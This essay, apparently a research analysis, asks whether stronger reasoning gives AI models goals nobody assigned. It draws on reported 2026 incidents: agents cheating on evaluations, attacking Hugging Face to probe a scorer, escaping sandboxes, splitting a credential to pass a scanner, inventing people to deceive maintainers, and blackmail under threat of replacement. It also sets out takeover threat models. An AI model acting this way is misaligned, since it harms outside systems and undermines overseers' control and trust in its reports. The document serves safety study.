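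Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model completes 40% of eight-hour tasks honestly and passes another 20% by cheating. Its 50% time horizon is longer than eight hours if testers count the cheated runs as successes, and shorter if they count them as failures. A rising time horizon could therefore partly reflect a growing tendency to cheat.

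### The same models in the opposite order

AISI's clearest evidence that stronger models break more rules comes from a later set of simulations. It gave OpenAI's models a security task and counted how often they also completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) on targets outside the task. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

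Part of this increase may come from ability. Suppose two models each begin an attack in 40% of runs, but one completes three-quarters of its attacks and the other a sixth. They would complete attacks in 30% and about 7% of runs, close to the real figures for Astra and Sol, despite being equally inclined to attack. *Just Do It!?*, a study of desktop agents, found a similar gap between intending an undesirable action and completing it. AISI did find that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, including inventing people to deceive developers, but these activities also take skill.

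Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems, so unclear instructions can't explain every case. In some runs it argued that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. This behaviour looks most like overzealousness. A model with a secret goal could ask for permission as a cover, but it would risk a refusal.

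OpenAI's own tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order. Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. OpenAI also concluded from its alignment tests as a whole that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

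Both sets of results could be correct. After an incident in July, OpenAI increased training against this kind of behaviour, and a model will probably improve most in situations that resemble its training. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. AISI's results may instead overstate the behaviour, since Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and acted more aggressively because no real person could be hurt.

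If Astra had a lasting goal of gaining access to other systems, we would expect it to break more rules than Sol in both sets of tests, unless it was hiding this goal from OpenAI. Astra broke more rules than Sol in one set and fewer in the other, which fits better with habits that depend on the situation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 incidents involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI later let two METR staff and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports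 that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had asked each agent to get a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and had told it that using any other method would count as failure. Yet for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw couldn't produce the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

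The agents soon worked out the flags by a forbidden method. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would inspect their work and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't include the inspection, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

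Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have several motives. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive for about 60% of the agents was to understand or access the scorer.

Score-seeking explains this better than overzealousness. An overzealous agent would do almost anything to make the specified flaw work. But many of these agents had already concluded that it couldn't work, and they kept looking for a way to pass. OpenAI's review of training supports this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and the training then reinforced them.

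Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Volunteering served neither the agent's assigned goal nor its own score, so it is the best candidate in these incidents for an unassigned goal other than scoring well.

However, OpenAI trains some agents to divide work and communicate, and believes the unauthorized messaging began as a generalization from that training. The agents also tended to accept goals from one another. One agent stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline. In such cases, the goal was assigned by another agent rather than a person.

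It is unclear whether helping other agents was a lasting goal. Agents had used similar message boards during training since May, so the habit wasn't confined to one evaluation. But we don't know whether an agent working alone on a web server would do anything to benefit other agents. The investigation didn't cover wider patterns of behaviour or how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents tried hard to deceive automated checks but showed little sign of trying to hide from people. A system with a lasting goal that people would oppose has good reason to hide from them, so this is some evidence against such a goal. The evidence isn't strong, because the records were too long for three people to read and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

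No agent tried to stop the others by alerting anyone at OpenAI, although the investigators found between three and six cases in roughly 1,300 records where an agent considered alerting a human. Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Copies of the same model, with the same abilities, made different choices. More than 90% of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in, but a few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

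### When agents mistake the internet for an exercise

Anthropic reported four cases in which a single Claude agent got into real systems during a security test, and overzealousness explains them fairly well. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

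At first Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. It then edited the evidence at particular points in the record and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that allowed it to continue.

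This suggests that better reasoning may not make models behave better. Mythos 5 used its reasoning partly to justify what it was already doing. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks chains of thought for signs of sabotage, also accepted the model's claim that nothing was real and would have missed the incident.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company it was targeting was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A model that wanted access to the company for its own purposes would have had little reason to respond this way.

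Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. It was assessing its own product, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

AISI had a similar incident in July, this time with internet access it had provided on purpose. It tested seven models on a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

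The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters against hacking. The task prompt named some systems as out of scope but, as OpenAI notes, it didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. These conditions explain how the attacks were possible, but not why Mythos 5 acted this way in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%, or why the other five models never did in 44 runs. Those five may have been less inclined to attack or less able.

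AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the limits. Either way, an agent with an ordinary assigned goal deceived people and tried to gain access to their systems. Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument predicts this even if the goal doesn't last beyond the task, so we can't infer a lasting goal from deception alone.

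### Making work look finished

Milder score-seeking may be common in everyday use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They often cheat on very hard tasks without making this clear. For example, after repairing a server, such a model might list many completed checks but leave out the test purchase that failed.

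The essay suggests that these models seek *apparent success*, meaning that they try to look as if they performed well, partly at the expense of performing well. The author thinks the cause is more likely a collection of habits that earned reward in training, because graders couldn't easily check the work, than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. When a user asks whether the model completed all its instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't, which a model protecting a secret plan would be unlikely to do.

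The account rests mainly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually difficult work. The more capable Opus 4.6 was less likely than Opus 4.5 to stop early, but the author thinks that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well. The author gives a 70% chance that these particular problems will become much smaller within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

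The essay also describes how score-seeking could become more dangerous. If developers reward models for results over longer periods, a model could learn to pursue apparent success over those periods, including by tampering with whatever people will later use to judge it. Score-seeking would then be hard to distinguish from a lasting goal.

### Can a test reveal a lasting goal?

Researchers have tried to provoke self-protective behaviour directly. In one Anthropic study, a model facing replacement could resort to blackmail. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a researcher named Lynch said that the team had closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, said the team had been very open that this was a stress test and not normal use.

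A model's choice to blackmail someone in such a test is still hard to interpret. If the scenario gives the model a job, it may resist replacement in order to finish the job. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether the model still resists when it has no job, or when its replacement would do the job equally well. They would also need to find the same behaviour in quite different settings, because a lasting goal would persist across them. Even then, a model trained on stories about AI might be playing the part the scenario suggests.

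### Changing inclination without reducing ability

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so most of this difference probably came from inclination, though a different harness can also change what a model is able to do.

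Training can change inclination too. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious software. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A rate of 30% is still alarming, but the drop would be surprising if harmful inclinations had to grow with ability. The comparison is weaker, however, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. In another experiment, adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training.

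Newer versions don't always behave better. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that this version has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. Such safeguards can prevent harm without changing what the model is inclined to do.

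The increase in ability is much clearer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in AISI's latest exercise, the two Astra models took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, the task required both abstract reasoning and the long pursuit of a goal, and the two improved together. But because AISI assigned the goal, a model could do well here without being inclined to attack anything unasked.

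Researchers would have to change the training itself to find out where an unwanted inclination comes from. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR has suggested removing specific parts of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model with impossible tasks and easily fooled graders, and another without them. If both copies could repair servers equally well but only the first tried to fool the checks, the developer could remove the inclination and keep the ability. If both still tried to fool them, the cause would have to be something else in their training, or the process of learning to solve hard problems itself.

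## What does the answer change about the risks of advanced AI?

If learning to solve hard problems itself produced unwanted inclinations, developers could not remove them without losing the ability. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* helps show how much this would matter for risk, because it sets out three conditions that a dangerous system would have to meet at the same time.

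*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is reasonably accurate about what the system would gain by getting and keeping power over people.

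A model could have advanced capability because it does better science than any person, even if it never runs a command. It could also learn how power works from history books. Agentic planning is therefore the condition that depends most on whether reasoning and goal pursuit develop together.

### What a link does to the odds

Suppose we give a future system a 0.8 chance of advanced capability and a 0.5 chance of agentic planning. (These figures are invented.) The chance that it has both is

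P(both) = P(capability) × P(planning, given capability).

| Assumed link | Chance of planning, given capability | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| The two coincide as rarely as the figures allow | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| No link | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only systems with advanced capability plan | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The bottom row resembles the one-way dependence in which good repairs need good reasoning. Soares argues for the opposite dependence, in which very capable systems have to pursue goals. Anyone who accepts this argument should raise the chance of planning from 0.5 to at least 0.8. The chance of both is then 0.8, twice the figure for no link.

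Adding strategic awareness as a third condition makes the links between the conditions matter more. If strategic awareness has a probability of 0.6 and the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 0.24. If they are linked, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, even with the same individual probabilities.

A system can meet the conditions without being harmful. Carlsmith's argument also requires strong incentives to build such systems. It must be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the power-seeking systems must then do over a trillion dollars of damage, and the damage must grow until nearly everyone has permanently lost power.

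A link between reasoning and unassigned goals would affect these later steps. If we keep the 0.4 and suppose one in twenty such systems would seek power harmfully, the overall chance is 0.02. If half would, it is 0.2. With these numbers, the overall chance depends more on whether reasoning brings unassigned goals than on whether it brings skill at planning.

### If reasoning brings goals of its own

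Yudkowsky and Soares believe that sufficiently strong reasoning brings both skill at pursuing goals in the real world and goals that nobody assigned. If they are right, no strong reasoner is safe by default, even one that has only done mathematics, and AI progress in mathematics is a warning sign of danger. Their book includes a fictional AI that takes over the world. Kraus notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that this AI can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, when its training ends.

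The likely harm is a takeover by a system that behaves well until it can win. Behavioural tests would be weak evidence against this, because such a system would have good reason to pass them. Evaluators would need to search the network's internal computations for goals and treat general reasoning ability as a reason for precautions, even in a model without tools. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people may see a problem inside a network and still be unable to fix it. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

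Kraus takes the danger seriously but finds Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence premature. A system with unwanted goals might fail to defeat people who secured their laboratories and used cheap models to monitor its outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on AIs too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that can. Kraus suspects they are assuming a sudden jump in ability, which is far from certain. Even if reasoning brings goals, developers might be able to make a strong reasoner safe with effort.

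A model that OpenAI used internally in 2026 appeared to fit Yudkowsky and Soares's warning. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the same model often kept trying when it met restrictions that had made earlier models stop.

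In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment where it ran, and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split an access credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour.

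But the model's success in mathematics may not have caused its persistence, because OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. Both actions also served a task that somebody had given it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Better memory for instructions probably would not remove a goal that conflicted with them.

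### If reasoning brings only the skill

The OpenAI episode better fits a second possibility, that strong reasoners become good at pursuing goals but get those goals from people. Byrnes comes close to this view, since he accepts Soares's link between long tasks and wanting but denies that catastrophe follows. Christiano's distinction between skill and desire is also compatible with it, although he expects powerful systems to want reward.

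The main dangers would then come from people who give AI systems harmful goals or specify harmless goals badly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic offers the same model to everyone as Claude Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users can access Claude Mythos, which blocks fewer of these requests. Restricting access this way makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who instructs the model.

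An AI agent can cause harm without malice when its task is badly specified. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts.

In this case, evaluators should measure how much harm a model can help a person do and how well its filters hold up against users determined to get past them. They should also give the model ambiguous orders to see whether it asks what the user means, and check whether it still follows a limit it read 200 commands earlier. Developers and governments would need to control who can assign goals to models and which goals they can assign.

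Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For example, if an administrator can't follow a proposed repair, her approval of it provides little protection.

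### If the two abilities can be separated

Drexler and Bengio think people can build AI that reasons powerfully without pursuing goals of its own, through designs such as bounded services or the Scientist AI. If they are right, developers can choose how much agency to build into a system, and governments can regulate that choice. For example, a regulator could require a licence to train models on long tasks, or limit how long a system may act before a person approves its next step, and laboratories could still build better theorem provers under either rule.

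Most of the harm would then come from people who turned reasoners into agents, or who carried out a reasoner's dangerous advice themselves. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects people to add agency wherever it is missing. If a system has no goal, they will give it one, and if a human stops contributing to a process, they will remove the human. He thinks that even if developers had solved alignment, competition would push people to hand over more and more authority, because each step works better locally. People could therefore lose control even if no system tried to take it.

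How well a government could regulate agency depends on how hard it is to add to a model that already reasons well. Evaluators should therefore give a strong reasoner a harness and a modest amount of practice at acting, then measure how good an agent it becomes. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a small model improved a great deal after practicing with an interface, which suggests that agency may be easy to add once a model can work out how to solve the tasks. If so, a rule that covers only finished agents would be easy to evade. Regulators would then also have to control access to the reasoner, much as in the previous case.

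### Accidents and takeovers

A system also has to pursue a goal fairly steadily to take control from people. In their hot-mess study, Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. If this continues, capable systems may cause accidents more often than takeovers. A takeover probably requires many steps toward the same end, but an agent can delete the only backup with one command. Evaluators worried about accidents should run the same long task many times and record the worst results as well as the average. Operators should keep backups and give agents narrow permissions.

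However, a system may need to be consistent only occasionally. If each attempt at a harmful plan has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A thousand attempts is a small number, given that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the calculation assumes that the system aims at the same harm in every attempt, which an inconsistent system might not do.

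Failed attempts can also reveal the problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the system caught and shut down with probability d, and otherwise has no effect. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that one ever succeeds is

p / (p + d).

With p at 0.001 and d at 0.1, the system has about a 1% chance of eventually succeeding. If nobody is monitoring it, d is zero and it will eventually succeed. So inconsistency protects people only if they notice the failures and act on them.

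### Do developers' safety rules test inclination?

Leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe when a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development if the protections are inadequate, and evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. These evaluations don't measure how likely a model is to use those capabilities.

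OpenAI's thresholds follow this approach. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if its capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if they could create new ones. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It leaves deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards for further research, but lists these as capabilities too.

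If strong reasoning always brought goals that nobody had assigned, a threshold for general reasoning would also give warning of dangerous inclinations. But OpenAI's tracked categories don't include general reasoning or mathematics. According to InfoCom, a more recent OpenAI proposal comes closer to such a threshold. It would set limits using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Before going beyond the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria for how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. On its own, it would therefore miss much of the progress that worries people who expect reasoning to bring goals.

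In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI was by then considering evidence about what its models were inclined to do when deciding whether to go ahead with training, along with security concerns and early signs that the Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

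The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a goal because new levels of capability bring complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

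The proposal covers inclination much more directly than the capability thresholds do. It advises developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and to watch for misaligned actions during training. It also advises them to set thresholds that would block progress and to track whether models recognize tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports.

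These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model could meet them and still behave badly in use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes during training, when it is less sure of a model's tendencies, and more on alignment as the model gains access to real systems.

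Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also combines the two kinds of evidence. It claims separately that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If reasoning and unassigned goals develop together, both claims could fail at once, so the argument is weaker than it would be if the two developed independently.

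In the September system card, evidence about what models can do and evidence about what they have done led to different decisions. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace rare experts. But it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of its models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

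### Better behaviour, or better at recognizing tests?

Anthropic's latest card, from November, covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and its restricted version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, and they could not complete most of the tasks without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

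The model had also become better at reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. If the sandbox results reflect ordinary use, the model's reasoning improved while its inclination to break rules became much weaker. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain in reasoning makes a model more inclined to break rules.

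Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk is "low". But he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. This criticism applies even more to judgments about a model's inclinations than to judgments about weapons risks, because it is harder to say what rate of sandbox escapes would be low enough.

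The Mythos 5.2 results are also uncertain because the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, evidence from inside the network suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

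A small independent experiment suggests that test awareness could have a large effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with an added line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days and used one obvious trap, so it doesn't show how much awareness affected Anthropic's own tests.

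Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook genuine warnings for tricks.

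In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less for the same reason, since it was told in the added line that the benchmark measured behaviour. Correcting every test result in the same direction would be a mistake, because the direction of the error depends on what the model thinks the evaluators want.

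Evaluators can reduce this problem by using evidence that doesn't come from tests. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that recognizes tests could distort their results, but it would find it harder to change the record of what its training rewarded.
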